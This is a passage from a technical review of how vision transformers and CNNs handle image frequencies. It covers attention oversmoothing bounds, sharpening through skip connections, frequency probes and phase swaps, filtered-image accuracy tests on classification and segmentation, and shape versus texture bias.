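A network has a limited number of layers, so what happens in the limit matters less than what each layer does. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound for one attention layer:

‖HC[SA(X)]‖ ≤ √(n·e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1)) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖HC[X]‖

Here X holds all the tokens, SA(X) is the output of one attention head, and HC subtracts the average token from each token. The matrix W_V computes the values, and its norm ‖W_V‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The number α is the largest absolute value of the attention scores before the softmax.

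The derivation splits X into its average and the remainder. Attention turns the average, which is the same for every token, into another constant, so only the remainder can contribute to the left-hand side. If no score exceeds α in absolute value, no attention weight can exceed e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1). The weights that the n tokens give to any one token therefore add up to at most n times this amount. The square root of that upper limit bounds the factor by which the attention matrix can lengthen the remainder.

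For 196 tokens and scores of at most 1 in size, no weight can exceed about 3.7%. The weights on one token add up to at most 7.2, whose square root is about 2.7. The bound guarantees shrinkage only if 2.7 times the norm of W_V is below 1, which requires a norm below about 0.37. Larger scores weaken the guarantee:

| Largest score in size | Factor for 196 tokens | Norm of W_V below which shrinkage is certain |
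|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 14 | 0.07 |

The bound is loose, so a factor above 1 does not mean that the layer amplifies differences. When all scores are 0, every token receives the same average and the differences disappear, but the bound still allows them to be multiplied by as much as the norm of W_V.

But a single attention step can increase the variation between tokens, even if attention acts as a low-pass filter when repeated. Suppose four tokens have the values 0, 0, 0, 12. If the third token puts almost all its weight on the fourth, and the others mostly keep their own values, the output is close to 0, 0, 12, 12. The sum of squared deviations from the mean rises from 108 to about 144. Every output stays within the range of the inputs, but more tokens lie far from the mean.

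Wang and colleagues extended the bound to the rest of the transformer block. Using several heads multiplies the bound by a constant. A skip connection adds 1 to it, so it always exceeds 1. A feed-forward layer multiplies it by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. A bound above 1 guarantees neither that differences shrink nor that they survive. They still argue that deep ViTs inevitably dilute high frequencies, reasoning that these components amplify the average and the differences by the same factor.

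Wang and colleagues checked the bound on a trained 12-layer DeiT, a ViT designed to need less training data. When they removed the skip connections, the differences between tokens fell roughly exponentially with depth. But the network had been trained with those connections, so this result does not show how the intact network behaves. Their measurements on complete 12-layer and 24-layer DeiTs are more relevant. The non-DC share of the features dropped in the deeper layers, and it dropped faster in the 24-layer network. To counter this, they designed AttnScale and FeatScale, two ways of strengthening the non-DC part.

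Park and Kim had cited the theorem but cautioned that a low-pass attention matrix does not guarantee that the whole attention block is low-pass. The skip connection and the value weights can reverse the matrix's effect.

### How skip connections and value weights can sharpen

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analysed the simplified update

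X_new = X + A·X·H

in which H combines the value matrix with the matrix that projects the result back into the token. The added X is the skip connection. If λ_A is an eigenvalue of A and λ_H an eigenvalue of H, then the update multiplies the corresponding part of the signal by

1 + λ_H · λ_A

The update multiplies the average by 1 + λ_H, because λ_A is 1 for the average. It multiplies the differences between tokens by a different factor, because their values of λ_A are smaller. The claim that the average and the differences grow equally is therefore not true in general.

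The two-token example shows how the sign of the value weight affects whether the difference between the tokens shrinks or grows relative to their mean. With only one channel, H is a single number. The eigenvalues of A are 1 for the mean and 0.4 for the difference, so a value weight of 1 multiplies the mean by 2 and the difference by 1.4. A value weight of −0.5 multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.8.

| | Tokens | Mean | Difference | Change in the ratio of difference to mean |
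|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10, 12 | 11 | 2 | |
| Value weight 1 | 20.6, 23.4 | 22 | 2.8 | × 0.7 |
| Value weight −0.5 | 4.7, 6.3 | 5.5 | 1.6 | × 1.6 |

The attention matrix is the same low-pass filter with either weight. The update adds the smoothed signal to the original when the weight is positive, which strengthens the mean most, and subtracts part of the smoothed signal when the weight is negative, just as photo-editing software sharpens a picture by subtracting a blurred copy.

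The positive weight also makes the tokens differ more in absolute terms but less relative to their mean. Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns the ratio of the differences to the mean, whereas their bound for a single layer concerns the absolute size of the differences, so evidence about one measure does not settle the other.

Dovonon and colleagues then analyze the same update repeated indefinitely. If all eigenvalues of H are positive, the average dominates and the tokens converge. If they all lie between −1 and 0, the part of the signal with the smallest λ_A dominates and the tokens remain different. When H has eigenvalues of both signs, the outcome depends on which factor is largest in absolute value. Without the skip connection, the average always dominates, in agreement with Wang and colleagues.

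Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, reach a similar conclusion from another direction. They treat tokens as the nodes of a graph and attention weights as the strengths of the connections. They then study filters of the form

w₀·I + w₁·A + w_K·A^K

where I leaves the tokens unchanged and A^K applies attention K times. Ordinary self-attention, without its skip connection, has w₁ = 1 and the other coefficients at zero. If all three coefficients are positive and sum to one, the filter is low-pass. If they are 1, −α and (−α)^K, with this α between 0 and 1 and K large enough, it is high-pass. For α = 0.5 the last term is negligible, and the filter is almost exactly the sharpening update with a value weight of −0.5.

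A high frequency on this graph means that strongly connected tokens have different values. These tokens may lie at opposite corners of the image, so graph frequency also does not correspond to cycles per image.

Whether trained transformers smooth or sharpen is a matter for measurement. Dovonon and colleagues calculated how each type of layer changed the ratio of non-DC to DC content in six image transformers. Positive numbers mean that the layer type raised the ratio:

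| Model and training data | Attention | Feed-forward | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti, CIFAR-100 | −0.165 | +0.425 | −0.073 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | −0.123 | +0.175 | −0.126 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | −0.535 | +0.061 | +0.157 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | −0.961 | +0.258 | +0.338 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet | +0.008 | +0.624 | −0.364 |
| DeiT3-L, ImageNet | −1.012 | −0.604 | +0.811 |

Attention lowered the ratio in five of the six models and left it almost unchanged in ViT-L. Feed-forward layers raised it in five. These results largely agree with Park and Kim's, even though their measure used only the highest frequency on the grid and this one uses every frequency above zero. Attention can sharpen its input, but ordinary training doesn't appear to usually produce attention that does.

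Whole networks varied more. They often smooth tokens with depth, but not always. Tokens became more alike with depth in the four largest ImageNet models in the table, but less alike in the ViT trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

Dovonon and colleagues also tried to control the effect by forcing the eigenvalues of H to be negative or positive during training. On CIFAR-100, attention then raised the ratio by 0.418 with negative eigenvalues and lowered it by 0.121 with positive ones, as the analysis predicts. On ImageNet, it did the opposite, lowering the ratio by 0.048 with negative eigenvalues and raising it by 0.043 with positive ones. They suggest that layer normalisation is responsible, because it multiplies each channel by a learned weight before attention, and a negative weight can reverse the effect of H.

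Their mathematical analysis leaves out layer normalisation and feed-forward layers, and it assumes that every layer uses the same attention matrix and weights. It disproves the claim that transformers must lose all differences between tokens, but it cannot predict how much a particular trained network will smooth.

### Token frequencies and image frequencies

Even if a ViT's attention smooths strongly, it smooths across tokens, not pixels. A 14 by 14 grid of tokens can represent at most 7 cycles per image along each axis, so the tokens' channels must encode any finer detail.

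If vertical stripes have a single frequency of f cycles per image, they advance by f/14 cycles from the start of one patch to the start of the next. Shifting the stripes by a whole cycle doesn't change how a patch looks, so only the fractional part of f/14 affects how neighbouring tokens differ. The frequency on the token grid is therefore exactly the distance from f to the nearest multiple of 14.

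| Stripes in the image (cycles per image) | Cycles from one patch to the next | Frequency on the token grid (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 | 4.29 | 4 |
| 63 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 112 | 8 | 0 |

Stripes of 112 cycles per image, the finest that the pixels can represent, put the same eight cycles in every patch, so all the tokens are identical before the model adds position vectors. The stripes have become the DC component of the token grid, the only part that repeated attention preserves. Even if attention replaced every token with the average of all tokens, the channels of that average would still encode the stripes.

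The table describes only the linear embedding. Nonlinear steps in later layers can convert fine detail into coarse signals about where that detail lies, as they do in a CNN. For example, the values in the row 10, 12, 10, 12, 11, 11, 11, 11 alternate only in the left half. A filter with weights −½ and ½ gives 1, −1, 1, −½, 0, 0, 0, and a ReLU turns this into 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Averaging neighbouring values then produces a slowly varying map that is positive on the left, where the finest possible pattern was present, and zero on the right. Information about fur can reach the last layers of either kind of network in this way.

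The image frequency that π represents in Park and Kim's analysis also depends on the size of the layer's grid. On ResNet-50's 112×112 grid, π corresponds to 56 cycles per image along each axis, and on the final 7×7 grid it corresponds to 3.5. A late convolution that strengthens the highest frequency on its own grid may therefore be strengthening quite coarse structure in the image.

A ResNet's final pooling step is a more extreme low-pass filter than any ordinary attention layer, because it discards everything except the DC component of each feature map. A ResNet can still be sensitive to fine texture, so low-pass attention does not by itself imply that a ViT is insensitive to pixel detail. However, smoothing across tokens can remove information about how one patch differs from another, such as which patch contains the dog's ear.

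Park and Kim infer from their analysis that low frequencies are informative to attention and high frequencies to convolutions. They support this with a separate test that adds noise to the input images. Only this test, not the feature-map spectra, provides evidence about image frequencies.

### Which image frequencies remain readable

A more direct approach is to test whether a layer's output still contains information about each frequency band of the original image. *Beyond Compression* reports such a test on three pretrained ViTs: two versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions.

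The test uses 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It divides the spectrum of each greyscale image into 12 bands, each with an upper limit about 1.5 times that of the band below, and calculates the share of the image's non-DC energy in each band. Keeping the ViTs fixed, it then fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, to 80% of the images and uses it to predict these shares for the remaining 20%. The score for a band is the correlation between predicted and true shares.

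In all three models, the average score was lowest just after the patch embedding, highest in the middle of the network, and lower again at the end. After the embedding, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.6 for the lowest band and 0.25 to 0.30 lower for the next band up. In every band, the middle layer scored higher than both the embedding and the final output.

One of the CLIP models cuts a 224-pixel image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The resulting grid of 7 by 7 tokens can represent at most 3.5 cycles per image along each axis, or about 5 along a diagonal. Eight of the 12 frequency bands lie entirely above that limit. Information about their energy still became more readable by the middle of the network, so the channels must hold it, rather than the pattern across tokens.

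The detail may still be present after the embedding, despite the low scores there. The energy of a wave is the square of its amplitude, and no linear probe can compute a square from the output of a linear embedding. For example, the alternation in the rows 10, 12, 10, 12 and 12, 10, 12, 10 has equal energy, but it shifts any weighted sum of their pixels in opposite directions. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn both rows into the same signal. The scores may therefore rise towards the middle because the same information becomes easier for a linear probe to read.

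The decline towards the output is also not specific to fine detail, since the score for coarse bands fell too. If attention gradually removed high image frequencies, the score for fine bands should fall most. In DINOv2, part of the decline occurs because the probe switches from the average of the patch tokens in the middle of the network to the extra classification token at the output. *Beyond Compression* attributes a loss across the whole spectrum to this switch. CLIP's last step, a learned projection to fewer dimensions, lost no more than random projections to the same number of dimensions.

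A network doesn't necessarily use every frequency band that the probe can read. The probe predicts one number per band, which describes how much fine structure the whole picture contains but not where it is. A network could also infer that number from the subject of the picture, because a meadow usually contains more fine detail than a clear sky. These results make it implausible that the tested ViTs discard all knowledge of fine detail in their early layers, but they don't measure how much the networks rely on that detail or how sensitive they are to it.

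### Phase and magnitude inside ViT and ResNet

Yıldırım swapped phases and magnitudes between the internal features of two images. Besides the two Fourier-based networks, he tested a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on 2,488 pairs of images from different classes. The networks chose among 100 ImageNet classes, so chance accuracy was 1%, and both labelled about 93% of unmodified images correctly.

For a real number, the simplest equivalent of phase is its sign. At a chosen layer, Yıldırım kept the size of every feature value from image A but gave it the sign of the corresponding value from image B:

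h_new = |h_A| · sign(h_B)

He then ran the remaining layers and recorded which image the predicted label matched. In the ViT's first block, predictions began to match the image that supplied the signs. By the last block, they matched it 91% of the time. Replacing every image's magnitudes with the average magnitudes of a batch left the ViT's accuracy above 90%.

The apparent difference between a ViT that uses signs and a ResNet that uses magnitudes was mostly due to where Yıldırım measured. Each ResNet block ends with a ReLU, which leaves no negative values, so the magnitudes hold all the information after it. Swapping signs there had almost no effect, and averaging the magnitudes reduced accuracy nearly to chance. When he swapped signs just before the ReLU in the late blocks, predictions followed the sign donor up to 88% of the time.

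A vector's signs largely determine its direction, which makes the high percentages less surprising. Let image A have the features (2, −1, −2, 1) and image B the features (1, −2, 1, −2). Combining A's magnitudes with B's signs gives (2, −1, 2, −1). Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the combined vector's similarity is 0.8 with B and 0 with A. A classifier that responds to direction will tend to choose B's label, whatever its architecture. Yıldırım acknowledges that this similarity is partly built into the procedure and treats the changed predictions as stronger evidence, but the same geometry helps to produce those predictions.

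To test the effect of spatial phase, which is different from the sign of a channel, Yıldırım took the Fourier transform of each feature map over its grid and swapped the phases between images. Swapping them near the second block of the ResNet made about 70% of predictions match the class of the image that supplied the phases. This share fell in later blocks, as the class information came to depend less on how features were arranged in space.

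Swapping only the DC component shows where that information went. The swap had no effect until the last few blocks, and just before the final pooling it moved 93% of predictions to the donor's class. That figure is a check on the method, because pooling passes on only the DC component and the network labels about 93% of unmodified images correctly. The gradual transfer before that point shows that the ResNet converts spatial patterns into the average strength of each channel.

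The ViT similarly transfers information to its classification token. Yıldırım's spatial swap changed only the patch tokens, and it affected fewer predictions in late layers. By then the classification token already held most of the information used for the prediction, so the weaker effect doesn't show that the ViT had become robust to changes in phase. In both networks, the final decision depends on a vector that has no spatial frequencies, and only tests that alter the input image can show which image frequencies shaped that vector.

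## Accuracy when fine or coarse detail is filtered out

Evidence that CNNs can classify images from very fine detail predates vision transformers. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 test photographs into frequencies up to 12 cycles per image and frequencies above 12, which in these small images repeat in less than 2.7 pixels. They gave each part separately to a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images. In eight examples, the network labelled the original and its high-frequency part correctly but mislabelled the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, while the high-frequency part is barely visible.

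Wang, Wu and colleagues chose these eight images to illustrate the effect, so the images don't show how common it is. When they also split images using singular value decomposition, a denoising method that separates an image's dominant patterns from the rest, they found far fewer such cases. This suggests that the network was using something more specific than random noise.

In a second experiment, they trained separate networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on unfiltered images:

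| Cutoff (cycles per image) | Accuracy after training on frequencies up to the cutoff | Accuracy after training on frequencies above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. Every network classified at least 93% of its own training images correctly, so those trained on fine detail had learned something, but what they learned was almost useless on ordinary photographs. Fine detail may still contain considerable information about the class, because the test images also contained coarse structure that these networks had never seen, which could have disrupted their predictions. When Yin and colleagues kept only the high frequencies in both the training and test images, their network reached about 50% accuracy on ImageNet.

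An ordinary CNN also appears to learn coarse structure first. After one pass through the training images, the ResNet-18 could correctly classify about 40% of them from frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels learned almost nothing from those frequencies, even later in training. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that CNNs learn coarse structure first because it predicts the labels best, and then learn fine detail, which improves their accuracy further.

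CNNs differ in how much fine detail they pick up. In the same study, a ResNet had a weaker tendency to use high frequencies than the older designs LeNet, AlexNet and VGG. Training a ResNet-18 with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, strengthened the tendency. The result of comparing CNNs with ViTs therefore depends on which CNN the researchers choose and how they train it.

### Filtering images for ViTs and CNNs

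Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, and in a longer version, *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, ran both low-pass and high-pass tests. They used 1,000 images in 430 of ImageNet's classes. Besides ViTs and ResNets, they tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches like a ViT but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. The networks differed in training data and in accuracy on the unfiltered images:

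| Network | Training data | Accuracy on unfiltered images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K (a larger collection), then ImageNet | 90.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 89.3% |
| Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet | 86.2% |
| Mixer-L/16 | ImageNet | 80.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | 940 million photographs with hashtags, then ImageNet | 90.4% |
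| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million photographs with hashtags, then ImageNet | 96.3% |

The ResNets lost accuracy faster than the ViTs under the low-pass filter, and the ViTs lost it fastest under the high-pass filter. Both papers present these results as curves, not tables. ResNet-50 (SWSL) started 7 percentage points ahead of ViT-L/16 and stayed ahead under mild low-pass filtering, but was less accurate under strong filtering. By the point where their curves crossed, it had lost 7 points more than the ViT.

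The Mixers behaved more like the CNNs, although they contain no ordinary convolutions beyond the patch embedding. They lost accuracy faster than the ViTs at low-pass bandwidths between 60 and 180. If the bandwidth is the width of a central square, as in Yin and colleagues' filter, this range corresponds to cutoffs of 30 to 90 cycles per image along each axis. Cutting an image into patches is therefore not enough to produce the ViTs' pattern. The difference could come from attention or from the ViTs' additional training data, which the Mixers lacked. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* acknowledges that factors other than architecture are nearly impossible to rule out with publicly available models.

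*What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the low-pass test on ImageNet test images. Accuracy again fell sharply for ResNets but only a little for ViTs. This study also used public pretrained models, so differences in training could again explain part of the gap.

ViTs and CNNs appear to differ in which frequencies they use, as well as in how well they cope with damaged images. In other experiments, Ghiasi and colleagues masked the background of each image. ViT-B/16's normalised top-5 accuracy (which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring ones) fell from 99.2% to 95.6%, while ResNet-50's fell from 98.0% to 89.7%. When they masked the object instead, the ViT still scored 31.6% and the ResNet 18.7%. These results suggest that ViTs may tolerate missing information of any kind, but such general tolerance cannot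 explain the high-pass results of Benz and colleagues, in which the ViTs lost more accuracy than the CNNs.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained a ViT-B, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 with the same data augmentations and filtered the full ImageNet validation set. On unfiltered images, the ViT-B scored 82.0%, the ResNet-50 79.8% and the ResNet-101 81.6%. The ViT was more accurate than both ResNets on low-frequency images and less accurate than both on high-frequency ones. The comparison with ResNet-101 is more informative because the two networks differed by only 0.4 points on unfiltered images, so a larger gap on filtered images must come mainly from one network losing more accuracy than the other.

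Two details make this result less precise than it seems. First, training can differ even when the augmentations are the same. Bai and colleagues describe training a ResNet-50 with the same 79.8% accuracy for 800 passes through the data, compared with 300 for ViT-B. Second, their printed formula for the low-pass filter keeps a Fourier coefficient if either its horizontal or its vertical frequency is low. The kept coefficients form a cross, whose arms include the finest vertical and horizontal stripes. The formula may be a misprint, because requiring both frequencies to be low would give the usual square. But if the experiment used the printed version, the "low-frequency" images still contained some very fine detail.

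### Robustness or lost information

Benz and colleagues argue that ViTs' lower reliance on fine detail makes them harder to fool, because high-frequency features are often easy to disturb without people noticing. Bai and colleagues see the same pattern as a weakness. They argue that ViTs fail to capture useful local detail, perhaps because repeated self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, and that this may be why ViTs need so much training data.

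A low-pass test cannot distinguish between these readings, because it measures only how much accuracy a network loses. Suppose two dog breeds have the same outline and differ only in their coats. A network that ignores fine detail can't tell them apart, so it scores 50% on both sharp and blurred photographs and loses no accuracy to blurring. Another network uses the coats and scores 90% on sharp photographs and 55% on blurred ones.

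Tasks that need fine detail, such as telling aircraft variants apart or finding small objects, can help distinguish between the two explanations for ViTs' lower reliance on high frequencies. If the lower reliance is mainly robustness, coarse structure or a little detail is enough for a ViT, so it should match a comparable CNN on sharp images and do better on blurred ones. If it reflects lost information, the ViT should do worse on sharp images when the classes differ mainly in fine detail, and training it to use more detail should improve its accuracy. Both explanations could also apply to the same ViT, with robustness gained on one task and accuracy lost on another.

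Bai and colleagues offer some support for the lost-information reading. They compared ViT-B with ConViT-B, Twins-SVT-L and Swin-B, three transformers that add convolution-like operations or process images at several scales. All four performed similarly on low-frequency images, but the other three did better than ViT-B on high-frequency ones. They were also more accurate on unfiltered images, with ConViT-B at 82.3%, Twins-SVT-L at 83.7% and Swin-B at 83.5%, compared with 82.0% for ViT-B.

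Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns partly from the predictions of another network, called the teacher, gave a similar result. ViT-B improved from 82.0% to 83.6% with a CNN teacher, mostly on high-frequency images. With a Swin-B teacher, it reached 82.8% and improved less on high frequencies. Bai and colleagues also designed a training method that disturbs fine detail, which raised ViT-B's accuracy by 1.2 points.

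But models that do better on fine detail aren't always more accurate overall. The same study trained ViT-B with one augmentation at a time. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.8%. Mixup raised it to 79.9%, and RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, to 78.8%. The three ranked in the same order on low-frequency images, but on high-frequency images RandAugment did best and CutMix worst.

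Among pretrained networks too, the one that does better on high frequencies can be less accurate on unfiltered images. Bai and colleagues found that performance on high frequencies improved with pretraining on ImageNet-22K (another name for ImageNet-21K) and with SimMIM, a pretraining method that hides patches and trains the network to predict their pixels. SimMIM improved it more, but its accuracy on unfiltered images was 83.8%, compared with 84.5% for ImageNet-22K pretraining. ResNet-101 also beat the ordinary ViT-B on high-frequency images but scored slightly lower on the originals, so a network that uses less fine detail can make up for it with other information.

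Object detection, which requires a network to find and label every object in a scene, depends more on detail than classification does. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested RetinaNet, a detector built on a ResNet-50, on 5,000 COCO images. Its mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 35.6% on the originals. The score fell by almost a quarter, to 27.5%, when they kept only frequencies within a radius of 128, even though that cutoff is higher than the highest frequency a 224-pixel image can represent along either axis. It fell to 10.7% when they kept only frequencies outside that radius. The researchers note that fine detail may matter especially for small objects.

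Yet in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, the detector recognised some objects better after the low-pass filter. Fine detail can therefore improve recognition of some objects and worsen it for others. The experiment included no transformer, so it doesn't show whether a ViT would lose less from the filter or score lower on the unfiltered images.

### ConvNeXt, CLIP and self-supervised encoders

More recent tests include CNNs and ViTs that are closer to current practice. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for networks tested on high-pass and low-pass filtered images:

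| Network | Type | High-pass score | Low-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 0.800 | 0.735 |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT | 0.564 | 0.735 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 0.607 | 0.709 |
| ViT-S/16 | ViT | 0.236 | 0.688 |
| CLIP RN50x16 | CNN | 0.693 | 0.580 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT | 0.523 | 0.749 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ViT | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ViT | 0.761 | 0.777 |

ConvNeXt-L did much better than ViT-L/16 on images containing only fine detail, as older CNNs did, but unlike them it scored the same as the ViT on images containing only coarse structure. A modern CNN can apparently use fine detail without doing worse than a ViT when that detail is missing.

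The CLIP networks share a training method, so they give a fairer comparison of architectures than networks from unrelated sources. The CLIP ResNet had the lowest low-pass score of all, well below the CLIP ViTs, but two of the three CLIP ViTs in the table had higher high-pass scores than the ResNet.

Patch size made a large difference. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 0.750 on high-pass images, while ViT-B/32, which has patches twice as wide, scored 0.523. One likely reason is that each patch is embedded as a token of 768 numbers, which has room for every colour value in a 16-by-16 patch but not for the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 patch. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that blurring or shrinking images changed the answers of the openly available OpenCLIP models on shape and texture tests more when their patches were 14 pixels wide than when they were 32.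 The paper suggests that small patches may bias a model towards fine texture. Two ViTs that differ mainly in patch size can therefore differ more in their reliance on fine detail than a ViT and a CNN do, so it is too broad to say that ViTs rely less on it.

Training matters too, at least for what a network's features contain. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a set of features. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images with text, while DINOv3, like DINOv2, learned from images alone. The paper kept only frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image and trained a simple linear classifier on each encoder's features, using 16 filtered examples per class. The table gives the average accuracy on filtered test images from 11 datasets:

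| Encoder | Accuracy from high frequencies alone | Share of accuracy on unfiltered images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

The classifier learned from filtered images, so these accuracies measure how much fine detail the features preserve, not how much an ordinary classifier would rely on it. They are evidence against a strong version of the lost-information reading, because DINOv2 is a ViT and a classifier using its features still reaches 60% of its usual accuracy without any coarse structure.

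Without filtering, DINOv3's largest advantages over SigLIP were 12.3 points on FGVC-Aircraft, which requires telling similar aircraft apart, and 4.7 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. These gains fit the prediction that preserving detail helps on tasks that need it, but the filtering results alone cannot explain them because the encoders differ in more than their use of fine detail.

### Filtering features in segmentation networks

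Segmentation labels every pixel, so it should depend on exact boundaries more than classification does. In *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, Kashyap (2026) tested three networks on colonoscopy images of polyps (CVC-ClinicDB) and photographs of skin lesions (ISIC2018). The networks were a CNN built on ResNet-50, a transformer built on Swin, and a state-space model, which scans an image as a sequence and carries a running summary from one position to the next.

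The main experiment filtered the networks' internal feature maps instead of the images. Kashyap removed every frequency above a normalised cutoff of 0.25 from feature maps throughout each trained network. He measured the result with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means perfect overlap. For comparison, he also applied a filter of the same nominal strength to the CVC images themselves. The table shows how much of its Dice score each network lost:

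| Network | CVC, features filtered | CVC, images filtered | ISIC, features filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100% | 20.0% | 9.4% |
| State-space model | 73.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| Transformer | 30.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The transformer's score fell the least in all three tests, which matches the low-pass results for ImageNet classifiers. The CNN's score fell the most on CVC, but on ISIC the CNN did slightly better than the state-space model. The dataset mattered at least as much as the architecture. Filtering the CNN's features made its predictions useless on CVC but lowered its score by less than a tenth on ISIC.

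Filtering the images lowered the CNN's score by only 20%, so the 100% loss from filtering its features doesn't mean that it depended entirely on fine detail in the images. Filtering features disrupts the signals that later layers expect, and doing so at many layers can compound the damage. Compounding doesn't explain the whole loss, however, because filtering only the second of the CNN's four encoder blocks lowered its Dice score on CVC by 0.537, from 0.960. The networks also have different numbers and kinds of layers, so the same cutoff may be a more severe test for some than for others.

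A model can tolerate filtered images but not filtered features. Kashyap trained the state-space model with Fourier augmentation, which alters the frequency content of training images. Its loss on filtered CVC images fell from 6.2% to 1.1%, but its loss with filtered features stayed at 73.2%.

The transformer lost the least accuracy on CVC when high frequencies were removed, but not because its features lacked fine variation. In 16-by-16 feature maps, high frequencies made up 10.7% of the energy in the transformer, 10.2% in the state-space model and 7.1% in the CNN. On ISIC, the transformer again had the most high-frequency energy and the smallest loss, but the other two networks did not follow the pattern. Kashyap trained each network only once per dataset and used different implementations of the state-space model for CVC and ISIC, so the small difference between that model and the CNN on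 ISIC could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

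## Fine detail, texture and object shape

Researchers often draw conclusions about texture and shape from results about frequency. They treat texture, such as fur or bark, as high-frequency because its patterns are fine, and shape, such as an animal's outline, as low-frequency because it is large. On this view, a CNN that does badly on blurred images depends on texture, and a ViT that does well on them depends on shape. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes ViTs as inherently prioritising global shape because of their patch-based attention. *Beyond Compression* treats both reliance on texture and sensitivity to high-frequency patterns as signs that networks favour particular frequencies.

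There is some basis for linking high frequencies with texture. Gavrikov and Keuper observe that textures are mostly local patterns in the higher frequency bands, and Subramanian and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on higher frequencies to tell patches of texture apart. But shapes can also contain high frequencies, and textures can contain low ones.

### Sharp outlines and broad stripes

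The earlier row of four black pixels followed by four white ones can also represent the outline of a white object on a black background. The row is its average brightness plus two waves, one with a single cycle across the row and one with three. The finer wave repeats every 2.7 pixels and has 41% of the coarser wave's amplitude. The row contains no texture, but its outline would be blurred without the finer wave.

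Texture can also be coarse. A striped towel that fills a 224-pixel image with three blue and three white stripes has a main frequency of 3 cycles per image, which is low even by the strict definition of Shao and colleagues. If the camera were 20 times as far away, the main frequency of the stripes would be 60 cycles per image, which is high by the same definition. A texture's frequency therefore depends on the camera's distance as well as the material.

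*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture without mentioning frequency, as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a picture packed with bottles is a texture, even though a single bottle is an object. The paper defines shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. These include contours inside the object's silhouette, such as the line of a dog's jaw, and many of them are thin and sharp.

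### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first tested people and CNNs on black silhouettes and edge drawings. The CNNs did much worse than the people, but this could have been because they had not been trained on such images. The researchers therefore created pictures that looked more like photographs, with two conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

They made these pictures with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the texture of another. The sources were 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 categories, all of which the four CNNs in the study had classified correctly. Combining them gave 1,280 cue-conflict images. The score is

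shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the CNNs' shape bias ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. When they trained ResNet-50 on images with randomised textures instead, its shape bias rose to 81%.

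ViTs were closer than CNNs to people in how much they relied on shape. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that DeiT-S had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 with about the same number of parameters, and that large ViTs put relatively more emphasis on shape. They also note that ViTs usually train with heavy augmentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

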